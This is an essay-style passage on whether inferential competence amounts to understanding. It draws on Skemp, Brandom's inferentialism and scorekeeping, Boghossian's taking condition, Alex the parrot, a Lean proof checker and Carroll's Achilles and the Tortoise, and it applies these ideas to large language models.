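# Inferential competence and understanding in artificial systems

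## What the question asks

Inferential competence is the ability to draw good inferences and avoid bad ones, reliably and over a wide range of subjects. Most adults have it, and some computer systems now seem to have it too. Philosophers of language and mind disagree about whether reasoning well is enough for a system to understand what it is doing. Some of the disagreement is about the systems, and much of it is about what "understand" means.

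A woman opens her curtains in the morning and says, "The street is wet all over, so it has rained." A large language model, a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, prints the same sentence after someone types in a description of the view. This short inference is enough to show the trouble with the word "understand". Does the woman understand what she has just done, and does the program?

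The question may be whether the speaker grasps what the two claims say, which we can call understanding the content. The woman knows what a street is, that nothing can be wet and dry in the same place at once, and that if it has rained, the washing she left on the line is wet too.

She may also understand the support, which means seeing that the wet street is a reason to believe it rained, and why. Rain wets the whole street, while a burst pipe or a neighbour washing his car wets one patch, so much of the support comes from the street being wet "all over". Someone who sees this also knows what would undermine the inference, such as a street-cleaning lorry passing at six in the morning.

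How she actually reached her conclusion is a separate question. Perhaps she looked at the street and inferred that it had rained. Or perhaps she had heard rain on the roof during the night and was sure of it before she saw the street, even though the street is what she mentions. Understanding the process means knowing which of these happened. In a language model, the process is a long series of arithmetical operations, and different routes through them could produce the same words. The model might have worked out its answer from the description of the street, or it might have produced "it has rained" because those words so often follow "the street is wet" in its training text.

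### A schoolboy and a mechanic

People have these kinds of understanding in different mixtures. Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, a paper on mathematics teaching, describes a boy who had learnt to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying as with whole numbers, and putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two original numbers combined. The method works for multiplication, but when he tried it on division, he got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 instead of 8. He had also learnt to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the other two and subtracting the sum from 180 degrees. He got ten questions right that way, then used the same method on exterior angles and got the next five wrong.

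The boy could presumably have explained how he reached 0.08, and he knew, at least roughly, what he had to work out. But he didn't know why counting digits works. It works in multiplication because tenths times tenths make hundredths, but when tenths are divided by tenths they cancel, leaving 48 over 6. Skemp describes knowledge like the boy's as "rules without reasons" and calls it instrumental understanding, as opposed to relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why. In another class, a student teacher asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, and the children said 300 square centimetres. When he asked why not square yards, they gave the bad reason that area is always in square centimetres.

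Understanding the support also comes in grades. The philosopher Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, ranks inferences by how much the thinker is aware of. In the fullest kind, she considers her premises, asks herself what else they give her reason to believe, sees that they support the conclusion, and knows the principle that makes the step a good one. In the next kind, she does all of this without knowing the principle, so the conclusion seems to her to follow but she could not say what makes it follow. Below these are quick, effortless inferences, in which the conclusion simply occurs to her. His example is inferring from last night's rain that the streets are wet this morning.

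A mechanic listens to a car roll across the yard and says that a wheel bearing is failing. She is right nearly every time. She knows what a wheel bearing is and why a worn one makes a noise, so she has the content and a good deal of the support. But she does not understand the process. If asked how she could tell from this noise, she may only be able to say "it sounds wrong", or she may confidently give a mistaken answer about the pitch. Some skilled people are better placed than the mechanic, who may never have learnt an explicit rule. Boghossian points out that someone who first learnt to work a phone by explicit rules will later do it while thinking about something else, and will try to retrieve the rule when the phone fails to respond.

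Content is harder to separate from the rest, but an imaginary case of Skemp's comes close. He pictures children who learn music purely as a pencil-and-paper subject. They memorise the names of the lines on the stave and how many crotchets make a minim, and in time they can transpose a tune from C major to A major, though they have never learned to connect the marks with sounds. Every transposition might be correct. The children know how the marks relate to one another, which counts for something, but whether that is enough for them to understand what they have written depends on what one thinks the content of a mark is, and philosophers disagree about that.

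### Inference, competence, performance

An inference is a move from one or more claims, the premises, to another claim, the conclusion, for which they count as support. Boghossian distinguishes an inference, which is something that happens, "a movement of thought", from an argument, which is a set of propositions with some labelled as premises. A textbook can contain the argument from a wet street to rain without anyone being persuaded by it.

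Philosophers disagree about how much must happen inside a thinker for a move to count as an inference. Boghossian requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe the core of inference more simply, as a transition between language-like mental representations guided by rules built into the system's architecture. The definition above is neutral between these views because it does not specify who counts the premises as support.

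A performance is a particular act of asserting or inferring, and competence is the ability behind it. Performance can overstate or understate competence. The boy's ten right answers made him look more competent than he was, and a tired adult who misreads a question will fail at something she can do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply this old distinction from cognitive science to machines. They write that performance is "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning evidence that further facts can overturn. A program may do well on a test because its training text included the questions or similar ones, or because some surface feature of the questions happens to go with the right answer. They mention models that could solve advanced mathematics problems but failed on variations of the old trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram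 of feathers. They add that failure needs the same caution, since something unrelated to the ability under test can cause it.

Much of this competence has little to do with formal logic. Anyone may infer "it is coloured" from "it is red" without using a rule about "and", "not" or "if". This is a material inference, which is good because of what its non-logical words mean. The term comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and the idea is central to the work of Robert Brandom, his colleague at Pittsburgh.

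Brandom holds that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. He ties understanding to the social practice of giving and asking for reasons, whereas others have tied it to feeling or inner experience. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) holds that understanding an utterance means knowing what the speaker has committed herself to by it, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it.

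Brandom gives his stock examples of material inference in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*: Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton, so Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh; there is lightning now, so there will be thunder soon. He uses such inferences to define formal inference. An inference is good in virtue of its logical form if it is materially good and stays good however its nonlogical words are replaced. "If it has rained, the street is wet; it has rained; so the street is wet" meets this definition, because any sentences can replace "it has rained" and "the street is wet" throughout. "The street is wet all over, so it has rained" does not, because replacing "wet" with "dusty" makes the inference bad.

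A traditional reply is that the speaker has left out a premise ("if the street is wet all over, it has rained") and that adding it makes the inference formally valid. Sellars called this a received dogma, and Brandom agrees. On their view, a person who accepts the step from lightning to thunder shows a grasp of the concepts of lightning and thunder, and there is no need to credit her with a hidden piece of logic as well. Brandom counts the thunder inference alongside the one about Pittsburgh, and the wet street inference belongs with them, though one might suspect that the thunder inference is good because of how storms behave and has little to do with meaning.

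### Constitution, requirement and evidence

Skemp imagines telling a child who has just learnt to multiply length by breadth that he may think he understands area but really doesn't. The child protests and points to his page of right answers. This raises the question of what those answers are supposed to prove.

He might mean that getting the answers right is what understanding *is*, in which case the page settles the matter. This is a claim of constitution. Brandom makes a far more careful one when he writes that grasp of a concept "consists in" mastery of at least some of its inferential relations to other concepts. By mastery he means a practical ability to tell what follows from what. If he is right, and the competence is of the proper sort, asking whether a competent reasoner also understands her concepts is like asking whether a figure with three straight sides is also a triangle. Brandom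 treats how people or machines achieve this mastery as a separate question, which he leaves to psychology and artificial intelligence research.

Or the child might mean that the page is a sign of something else, as a fever is a sign of infection. Signs can mislead, and here five wrong answers about exterior angles were enough to overturn the conclusion drawn from ten right ones about triangles. If competence is only evidence of understanding, the source of the performance matters a great deal, because a rival explanation such as memorising can undermine that evidence.

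A third kind of claim is that inference requires understanding, or the reverse. Boghossian holds that nothing counts as an inference, in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge, unless the thinker has some appreciation that the premises support the conclusion. He sets "machine inferences" aside for a related reason, which is that we do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning and at most blame whoever designed, built or used them. He allows that a thinner notion of inference may fit what machines do. But on his terms a program could match a good reasoner sentence for sentence and still have inferred nothing, and we would have to establish that it understood before we could say that it inferred. Understanding may also require inference. Perhaps nobody can understand "it has rained" without being able to draw conclusions from it, and this could be true even if drawing conclusions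 were not sufficient for understanding.

Many disputes about machines confuse these claims. A critic who discovers that a model's correct answers came from memorised text may conclude that inferential competence is not understanding, but the discovery shows only that those answers were poor evidence. A defender of the constitution claim can reply that reciting memorised answers was never competence. A developer who reports a high score on a reasoning test may announce that the model understands. The score is evidence of competence, but to infer understanding from it, the developer needs either the constitution claim or a separate argument that competence is a reliable sign of understanding.

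The answer can also depend on the kind of understanding in question. Brandom's "consists in" claim is about grasping concepts, or content. The mechanic is fully competent but cannot say how she does her work, so competence at a task does not amount to understanding the process.

### What a language model is

A large language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", a trained model will probably rank "be" highest. Training begins with pretraining, in which an automatic procedure works through a body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources, and repeatedly adjusts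 the weights to reduce the prediction error. The pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of prompts with suitable responses and then on people's rankings of alternative responses, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. The most advanced models are also trained to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These reasoning models consistently do better on reasoning tasks than models without this training, and writing out the reasoning lets them solve problems whose steps must be done in sequence.

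The fact that a model predicts tokens does not show that it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. A system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does, and later training has other objectives. It would also be a mistake to treat the chain of thought as a transcript of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that models sometimes perform better after training on nonsensical traces. Whether a model is conscious is a separate question, since showing that it grasps contents or reasons would leave open whether it feels anything.

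Eight cases, some real and some imagined, test these distinctions in different ways. The first two are a parrot that says "That's red" and a program that checks proofs, which is considered alongside Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The next three are speakers who infer but have no word for "if", a machine that talks like a person, and a speaker built from simpler abilities. The last three involve language models: a chatbot asked for its reasons, a model that explains how it adds, and models tested on knowledge of their own states. In each case one can ask which kind of understanding is present, and whether behaviour alone could show it.

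## A parrot that says "That's red"

Suppose someone trains a parrot to make the noise "That's red" when it sees a red thing, in just the circumstances in which a human observer would say the words. Robert Brandom has often used this example. Wanderer (2008), in *Parrots*, a chapter on Brandom's philosophy, quotes a version in which the bird says "Raawk, that's red". Wanderer points out that John Locke also began his discussion of language with the difference between human talk and parrot talk.

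The bird and the observer make the same sound in front of the same things. Brandom holds that only the observer understands it, and he explains the difference by what she can do with the sentence.

### What the parrot and the observer share

Both have a reliable tendency to respond in distinct ways to distinct stimuli, which Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*. Such dispositions are common. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts its surroundings into two kinds. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the room is cold, but nobody thinks it has the concept of cold.

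The observer needs the disposition too, because someone who could not tell red things from other things would have nothing to report. Brandom calls this the trivial thesis of empiricism, since no philosopher has ever denied it, but philosophers disagree about what else she needs.

Brandom takes his answer from Wilfrid Sellars's essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". As he reads it, the ability to report what one sees combines the disposition with the ability to take up a position in the game of giving and asking for reasons, the practice in which speakers make, challenge, defend and withdraw claims. When the observer says "That's red", she makes a claim, which can serve as a reason for other claims and for which someone can demand a reason. She can tell in practice that if the thing is red it is coloured, that if it is scarlet it is red, and that if it is red it isn't green. The parrot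 does not treat anything as following from its noise. The noise means something only to people, who can draw conclusions from it as they do from the reading on a measuring instrument.

A story of Sellars's shows that the two abilities can be separated. John works in a tie shop and is good at reporting colours by daylight. Then the shop gets electric lights, and under them he calls some ties green that he finds are blue when he takes them outside. Once he knows about the problem, he is still disposed to say "green", but he holds back, and in time he learns to say "It looks green" instead. He responds to the tie exactly as before but no longer endorses the claim that it is green. Sellars used the story to argue against Descartes, who had treated knowledge of how things look as a secure starting point for knowledge of how they are. If Sellars is right, people must be able to say that ties are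 green before they can say that a tie merely looks green.

Brandom accepts that an observer who looks at a thing and says "red" straight off has not inferred anything. But her report still gets its content from its place in inferences, and he concludes that no language could consist only of observation reports. People who called out colours all day and never concluded anything from them would understand the words no better than the parrot does.

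Inference is not enough for a word like "red" either. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, uses "hyperinferentialism" for the view that a sentence's meaning depends only on which sentences one may infer it from and which one may infer from it. He thinks this is true of logical words and perhaps some mathematics, but very implausible for "red", because using the word properly includes applying it to red things on sight. His own view allows for this because he counts the step from the visible presence of something red to the consequences of calling it red as an inference in a broad sense.

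Brandom's *Articulating Reasons* (2000) adds the missing ability in stages. A pigeon taught to peck one button for red things and another for everything else can classify things by color. A parrot taught to make a noise instead gives a vocal response, but not yet a verbal one. The next stage is an imagined community with a rule that one ought to make a certain noise when red things appear. Even its members do not yet have the concept of red. They have it when the noise also counts as a reason for making other moves, and as something they may have to give a reason for.

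Brandom's *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* draws the same line with the terms *sentience* and *sapience*. Sentience is awareness in the sense of being awake, which people share with cats and which, as far as anyone knows, only living things have. Sapience is conceptual understanding, and a sapient creature acts as though reasons matter to it. The thermostat is neither sentient nor sapient. The parrot is sentient but fails Brandom's test because it lacks conceptual understanding. Wanderer argues that this distinction need not rank humans above other creatures, though it can sound like contempt for animals. On Wanderer's account, the aim is to find the criteria people already use in practice when they treat someone as one of "us".

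### Keeping score

Brandom gives his full account of sapience in *Making It Explicit* (1994). It starts from the idea that asserting something means undertaking a commitment. *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* describes this as a combination of authority and responsibility. The speaker authorizes others to repeat her claim and reason from it on her word, and she takes responsibility for justifying it if someone properly challenges it. She is also committed to what follows from the claim, whether or not she has noticed. For example, someone who believes that Kant revered Hamann, and that Hamann was the Magus of the North, is committed to the claim that Kant revered the Magus of the North.

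Entitlement is the right to make the claim. Competent speakers have it by default, but a speaker who cannot answer a proper challenge loses it, and others may no longer rely on her word. So someone can be committed without being entitled. A careless man who promises to work in his office all day tomorrow and also to drive a friend to the airport that afternoon is committed to both, although he can't do both.

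Brandom defines two claims as incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A person can be committed both to the claim that a vase is red all over and to the claim that it is green all over, perhaps because she has forgotten what she said last week, but then she is entitled to neither.

He uses incompatibility to define a kind of entailment. One claim, *p*, entails another, *q*, if everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. If I(*p*) is the set of all claims incompatible with *p*, the definition is:

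*p* entails *q* if and only if I(*q*) ⊆ I(*p*)

Being a mammal entails being a vertebrate, because whatever rules out being a vertebrate, such as being a squid, also rules out being a mammal. The reverse does not hold, since being a reptile rules out being a mammal but not being a vertebrate. Similarly, "it is red" entails "it is coloured". Being colourless rules out both, but being green rules out only "it is red".

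This definition of entailment is roundabout, but it doesn't use the idea of truth, and Brandom can derive from it the sense in which a claim commits a speaker to its consequences. Suppose a woman says that her pet is a mammal. She must be ready to answer any proper challenge, and the standard way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it, with at least a provisional right to do so. "It's a squid" challenges the claim that her pet is a vertebrate. By the definition of entailment, it also challenges the claim that her pet is a mammal, so she already has to answer it. The same is true of every other challenge to "vertebrate", so in taking responsibility for "mammal" she has also taken responsibility for "vertebrate".

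Many ordinary inferences, such as the one from a wet street to rain, are looser than this and pass on entitlement without commitment. A red sky at sunset entitles a sailor to expect fine weather but doesn't commit him to expecting it, because he may also have seen that the barometer is falling, which entitles him to expect a storm.

On this account, understanding an assertion means knowing how it changes what everyone is committed and entitled to. Brandom compares this to keeping score in a game. When someone asserts *p*, the scorekeeper first adds *p* to her commitments, along with everything *p* commits her to. He then adds the claims *p* entitles her to. Finally, he removes her entitlement to any claim incompatible with her commitments. There is no official score, and each speaker keeps a score for everyone, including himself, using his own beliefs to work out what follows from what.

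For example, Ana and Ben are talking about a vase they see in a shop window. Ben, who works in the shop, unpacked the vase in daylight that morning and saw that it was yellow. He also knows that the window's red lamps make yellow things look red. Ana knows none of this.

| Move | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says that the vase is red. | Ana is committed to "red", "coloured" and "not yellow", and entitled to all three because she can see the vase. Ben is entitled to "red" on her word. | Ana has the same commitments and is provisionally entitled to them. Ben is committed to "yellow", so he is not entitled to "red", even on her word. |
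| Ben says that it is yellow. | Ben is committed to "yellow", "coloured" and "not red". Ana is still committed to "red". Each owes the other a reason. | The commitments are the same. Ana owes a reason. Ben is entitled to "yellow" because he saw the vase in daylight. |
| Ana says that she is looking straight at it. | Ana has given a good reason and is entitled to "red" again. Ben still owes a reason. | Ana is entitled to "I am looking at it" but not to "red", because looking is a poor guide under red lamps. |
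| Ben tells her about the lamps and the unpacking. | Ana accepts what he says. Ben is entitled to "yellow". Ana is still committed to "red" but no longer entitled to it. | Ana may now rely on his word about the lamps. She is still committed to "red" and still not entitled to it. |
| Ana says that it only looks red, then. | Ana has dropped her commitment to "red". She is entitled to "yellow" on Ben's word. | The same. |

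The scores differ from the first move on because Ben has premises that Ana lacks. Her reason in the third move is good on her score and bad on his, though they agree about what she said. In her last remark she stops endorsing the claim, as John did in the tie shop, although the vase still affects her eyes as it did before.

Brandom uses the difference between the scores to explain what it is to credit someone with knowledge. A scorekeeper has to attribute a commitment to the other person, attribute entitlement to it, and undertake the same commitment himself. After the first move, Ben does the first two but not the third, so he does not count Ana as knowing that the vase is red. The third step replaces the traditional condition that what someone knows must be true, because taking a claim to be true is just endorsing it. Ben can do all this without logical vocabulary, since he can treat "yellow"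 as ruling out "red" without having a word for "if" or "not".

The parrot would say "That's red" in front of this window as promptly as Ana did. Ben could tell it that the vase was yellow, but the parrot would have no claim to defend or withdraw.

### Content, support and process

Brandom's account is mainly about understanding the content, but it also covers a good part of understanding the support. When Ana sees that red lamps undermine the evidence of her eyes, she shows that she can tell good support from bad. But Brandom describes this ability as a kind of know-how, which need not include knowing why the support is good. Ana may not know why yellow things look red in red light. She could be an excellent scorekeeper and still fall short of the fullest kind of inference on Boghossian's scale, in which the thinker knows the principle behind the step.

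Brandom's account does not cover understanding the process that produces a claim. Ana probably knows very little about how her eyes and brain produced her report, and Brandom does not require her to. She can defend her claim by saying "I am looking straight at it," and Ben can keep score without deciding whether that also describes how she came to make the claim.

A single utterance cannot show that Ana understands and the parrot doesn't, since by hypothesis they both produce it. But it is harder than it looks to suppose that the parrot matches Ana in *every* circumstance. After Ben's explanation, Ana no longer says "That's red" in front of the window. To match her, the parrot would also have to fall silent when it heard about the lamps, and start again if Ben admitted he had been joking. A parrot that did this across a wide range of remarks would be treating what people said to it as reasons.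 The example works because we imagine a parrot that matches Ana only as long as nobody tells her anything relevant.

On Brandom's view, behaviour can show a great deal if there is enough of it and it includes responses to other people's claims. But commitment concerns what a speaker *ought* to accept, and is not itself a pattern of behaviour. Having said "red", Ana is committed to "coloured" even if she never draws the conclusion. A record of what she tends to say would not settle what she ought to say, because that requires someone to treat what she says as correct or incorrect, as Ben does.

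### Animals and concepts

Alex, a grey parrot whom the researcher Irene Pepperberg worked with for thirty years, could do much more than Brandom's imaginary parrot. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, accepts Brandom's standard for the sake of argument and claims that Alex met it. Alex could name an object's colour, shape and material, but Nelson concedes that this would not convince a follower of Brandom, because a bird might learn all three labels without treating any of them as following from another. He therefore relies on Alex's use of numbers.

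The argument comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a deck of cards and asks "How many?", you cannot answer until you know whether they mean packs or cards. A statement of number is always about things of some kind, so Nelson argues that a creature that can say how many there are must grasp the connection between the number and the kind. Alex could label sets of up to six objects with 78.9 per cent accuracy. In other tests, the tray held red and blue wood and red and blue wool, and the experimenter asked how many there were of one of the four kinds.

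Brandom requires a speaker to grasp both the circumstances and the consequences of applying a word, and Alex may have learnt only when to apply number words. Some children can answer "How many marbles?" but fail when asked for a particular number of marbles. Pepperberg therefore also tested Alex in the other direction, by asking him which colour there were five of, for example. He was right 87.9 per cent of the time and made no mistakes in the first ten trials. When there was no set of five on the tray, he began to answer "none", although nobody had taught him to. He could also add the contents of two cups that he saw one after the other, with 84.3 per cent accuracy on first attempts, but he kept answering "six" when one cup held five items and the other was empty.

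A sceptic may suspect that Alex was picking up cues from people, as the horse Clever Hans did. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he stopped tapping when the questioner's posture relaxed. Nelson replies that nobody's posture could have told Alex which word to say. Pepperberg also mixed different kinds of question in one session and, where possible, used listeners who could not see the objects. The controls were imperfect, and when she tried hiding objects in a box that only the bird could see into, it was hard to hold the birds' interest.

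The results are strong evidence that Alex had much more than a habit of making noises at things, but it is less clear that they show inference in Brandom's sense. A sorting machine with a camera could pick out the blue wooden blocks, count them and print "4", and it could also run the search in the other direction, yet Brandom would presumably class it with the thermostat. In the tests that Nelson describes, nobody gave Alex information that undermined his answer to see whether he would withdraw it. The closest case is when a trainer mistakenly scolded one of Pepperberg's birds for a right answer and the bird repeated it. The bird may have been standing by its claim, but it did not defend it. Nelson suspects that no evidence would satisfy some philosophers, but a bird that changed its answer when it heard about red lamps ought to satisfy a follower of Brandom.

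In *Brandom and the brutes*, Griffin (2018) questions the standard itself. He grants that the practice of giving and asking for reasons is sufficient to give words and beliefs their content. Brandom also treats it as necessary, but Griffin finds no argument that takes Brandom from sufficiency to necessity. He suspects that Brandom mistakes what we need in order to *ascribe* a belief to a creature for what the creature needs in order to *have* one. He argues against the requirement by citing Robert Kirk's thought experiment about a species of ingenious engineers who have no language or social life.

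Griffin adds that even scorekeeping may not be limited to speakers. In a study by James Gould, honeybees learnt to collect food from a platform floating in the middle of a lake. When they returned to the hive and danced to show where the food was, no other bees went. After the experimenters towed the platform to the far side of the lake, the same foragers recruited many bees. On one reading, the bees in the hive registered what the foragers were committed to and declined to endorse it, as Ben did with Ana. Griffin does not insist on this reading, and his objection does not depend on it. A simpler explanation might be that bees do not fly to places over water.

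Brandom has an argument for understanding content in terms of norms. If we define beliefs by the behaviour they cause, it is hard to see how anyone could hold two incompatible beliefs, because nobody can be in two states that cause incompatible behaviour. But people can have incompatible commitments, just as they can make incompatible promises. He also holds that claims are *about* things because speakers assess each other's claims from different points of view. For example, Ben can separate what Ana believes about the vase from what he takes to be true of it. One might add on Brandom's behalf that a creature living alone has no other score by which its own could count as mistaken.

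I doubt this closes the gap. A solitary engineer whose bridge collapses has learnt, without being told, that something was wrong with its reasoning about loads. Brandom would need to show that a collapse can count as a correction only for someone who already exchanges reasons with others. Until he does, his account describes one way of having concepts, perhaps the richest, but doesn't rule out others.

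More recent work tries to show that animals without language meet even the demanding version of the standard. In *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, Nelson (2024) argues that crows and amazon parrots grasp the concepts of same and different. They can match pairs of items by the relation within each pair, so that two identical shapes go with two other identical shapes. He also finds commitment among chimpanzees. A lower-ranking chimpanzee makes a sound called a pant grunt to a higher-ranking one. Nelson argues that by grunting, or failing to, it commits itself to a place in the hierarchy, and that others can draw inferences from this and hold it responsible.

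This comes closer to Brandom's account than the number tests do, because other animals respond to what the chimpanzee does. But for Brandom, a claim must both serve as a reason and be something one can give reasons for. A grunt has consequences, but it is hard to see what a chimpanzee could offer in support of it if another chimpanzee challenged it.

### Does anyone have to grasp everything?

If concepts get their content from their inferential relations to other concepts, nobody can have just one. This is holism about meaning, and Brandom accepts it. He writes that concepts must come in packages, though not necessarily in "just one great big one". But it is not obvious where a package ends. To grasp "red", Ana needs "coloured" and "green", and to grasp those she needs further concepts, and so on, perhaps through the whole language.

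Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore ask which inferences a word's meaning depends on. Anyone who answers "only some of them" needs a way to pick those out. If the answer is "all of them", two people who disagree about anything relevant will mean different things by their words. For example, Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus. If he meant something different by "electron" from what physicists mean now, they cannot contradict him by denying that electrons orbit the nucleus.

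Sellars counted an inference as part of a concept only if it would still hold in different circumstances. Any coin would melt at about 1083 °C if it were copper, so the inference from being copper to melting at that temperature belongs to the concept of copper. If every coin in my pocket happens to be copper, I can infer that this one is, but a nickel would not become copper if I put it in my pocket, so that inference does not belong to the concept. On this view, a person who is wrong about the laws of nature has defective concepts as well as false beliefs. Brandom considers this approach workable, but in *Making It Explicit* he counts all the inferences. He then has to explain how people understand each other at all, and he gives three explanations.

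People who mean different things by the same words can still be talking about the same thing. A Zoroastrian who worships the sun draws conclusions from "the sun is up" that other people would not, but they are all talking about the sun.

Brandom also rejects the assumption that understanding someone means having a copy of her idea in your head. Suppose a hunter points at an animal, says it is a deer and raises his gun, but you can see that it is a horse. You understand him if you can work out what follows from his remark given his beliefs (he will shoot) and what follows given yours (he will hit a horse). Brandom compares this to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who share a dance while doing different steps.

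The third explanation is that a concept is a rule that binds anyone who uses it, no matter how little of the rule they know. A person who calls a coin copper is committed to the claim that it melts at 1084 °C, even if she has never heard of melting points. Two people with very different beliefs about copper can therefore be bound by the same rule.

Fodor argued that it does not help to say that Rutherford's meaning was *similar* to ours, because the words we would use to describe the similarity, such as "charge" and "proton", also differ in meaning. Brandom replies that Rutherford and today's physicists do share the noises they make and the circumstances in which they make them. Both would apply "electron" to a flash of lightning, and both would keep their hands off metal carrying a high-voltage current. So the dispositions that people share with parrots and thermostats help to keep different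 speakers' meanings similar.

These replies do a good deal to show that holism is compatible with communication. They also mean that nobody has to grasp the whole of a concept to use it, since the rule for "copper" can go far beyond what any speaker knows. But on the third reply, being bound by a concept is different from understanding it. The woman who has never heard of melting points is committed to the coin's melting at 1084 °C, but she does not understand that part of the content. Understanding the content must then be a matter of degree, and Nelson quotes Brandom as saying that conceptual abilities are "not an all-or-none affair".

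The reply also applies only to someone already playing the game. A parrot that squawked "copper" would not have committed itself to anything about melting points. Brandom gives no minimum number of inferences a creature must master before its noises count as moves, and it would be surprising if there were one. Being treated as a player by the other players may not settle the matter, because adults ask small children for reasons long before the children can give good ones, and people who keep parrots talk to them as well.

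## A proof checker and Carroll's Tortoise

Unlike the parrot, which draws no conclusions from "That's red", a proof checker works almost entirely with inferences. It is a program that reads a proof written in an exact formal language and tests whether every step follows from what came before. Many mathematicians use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. If making a good inference required seeing why it is good, Lean would have to see why a great many inferences are good.

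Modus ponens is the rule that leads from "P implies Q" and "P" to "Q". To apply it in Lean, a user who has a proof `h` of "P implies Q" and a proof `p` of P writes `h p` as a proof of Q. Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So it looks up what `h` proves, finds an implication, and compares the antecedent with what `p` proves. If they match, Lean accepts `h p` as a proof of the consequent. If they don't, it prints an error message.

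This procedure doesn't depend on what P and Q mean. P could be "it has rained" or "17 is prime", or the user could leave it as a bare letter, so Lean doesn't need to understand the content. Its programmers knew that modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood, but the program can apply the rule without containing that claim. Suppose a user declares as axioms that the street is wet and that a wet street implies rain. Lean will accept a proof that it has rained, and will still accept it if she adds that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past.

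A story by Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, raises a problem for the argument that Lean doesn't really infer anything because it never accepts that its inferences are good.

### Achilles and his notebook

Lewis Carroll published *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in *Mind* in 1895. In an introduction of the same title, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that the story drew no response in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had replied at once to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers now treat the story as a classic.

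Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise gets him to write down a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

They agree that Z follows from A and B. Someone might grant this and still doubt A or B. Someone else, the Tortoise suggests, might accept A and B but not accept a further claim:

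- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles thinks such a person should give up Euclid for football. The Tortoise asks Achilles to pretend that the Tortoise is that person, and to use logic to force it to accept Z.

Achilles asks it to accept C, and the Tortoise agrees, provided that he writes C in his notebook. Now, he says, it must accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that he has just made another claim of the same sort, which it might also have failed to see:

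- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise also accepts D, once Achilles has written it down. Achilles is sure he has finished, but the Tortoise asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles replies that logic would force it to, because anyone who accepts A, B, C and D must accept Z. The Tortoise has him write that down too, as E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

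The Tortoise accepts every claim Achilles asks it to, but it doesn't conclude Z. Achilles's mistake was to treat C as a missing premise, when Z already followed from A and B. Adding C gives the Tortoise one more true claim to accept, but it still has to infer Z from the claims it has accepted.

The same thing happens in Lean. A user could add C to her premises, but to use it she would have to apply it to A and B, which takes the same kind of step as inferring Z from A and B directly. Lean can take such steps because its programmers built the rule into how the program runs. It can therefore infer Z without any of the truths about the inference that the Tortoise has accepted but cannot use to reach Z.

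So if accepting that an inference is good means adding one more premise, that acceptance cannot explain how a thinker reaches the conclusion. But the thinker might still have to appreciate in some other way that the premises support the conclusion.

### The taking condition

Paul Boghossian is the best-known defender of that idea. *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) is about reasoning that a person does herself, including the quick, effortless kind. Under his taking condition, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because she takes them to support it.

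Boghossian wants the taking condition to separate inference from association. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), he describes a depressive who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with "But there is so much suffering in the world." The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the depressive has not inferred the second from the first. People often reason from premises that don't support their conclusions, and we call that bad reasoning, so the fact that fun is no evidence of suffering doesn't show that the depressive isn't reasoning. Boghossian concludes that the depressive isn't reasoning because he doesn't *take* the one thought to support the other. The distinction matters for machines too, since Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, claim that language models only produce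 text from learned associations.

Boghossian also argues that the taking condition explains why we hold people responsible for how they reason but not for what thoughts happen to occur to them, since it makes inference something a person does. It gives a meaning to the "so" in "The street is wet, so it has rained". It also explains how two people can make different kinds of inference from the same premises to the same conclusion, if one thinks the premises guarantee the conclusion and the other thinks they only make it likely.

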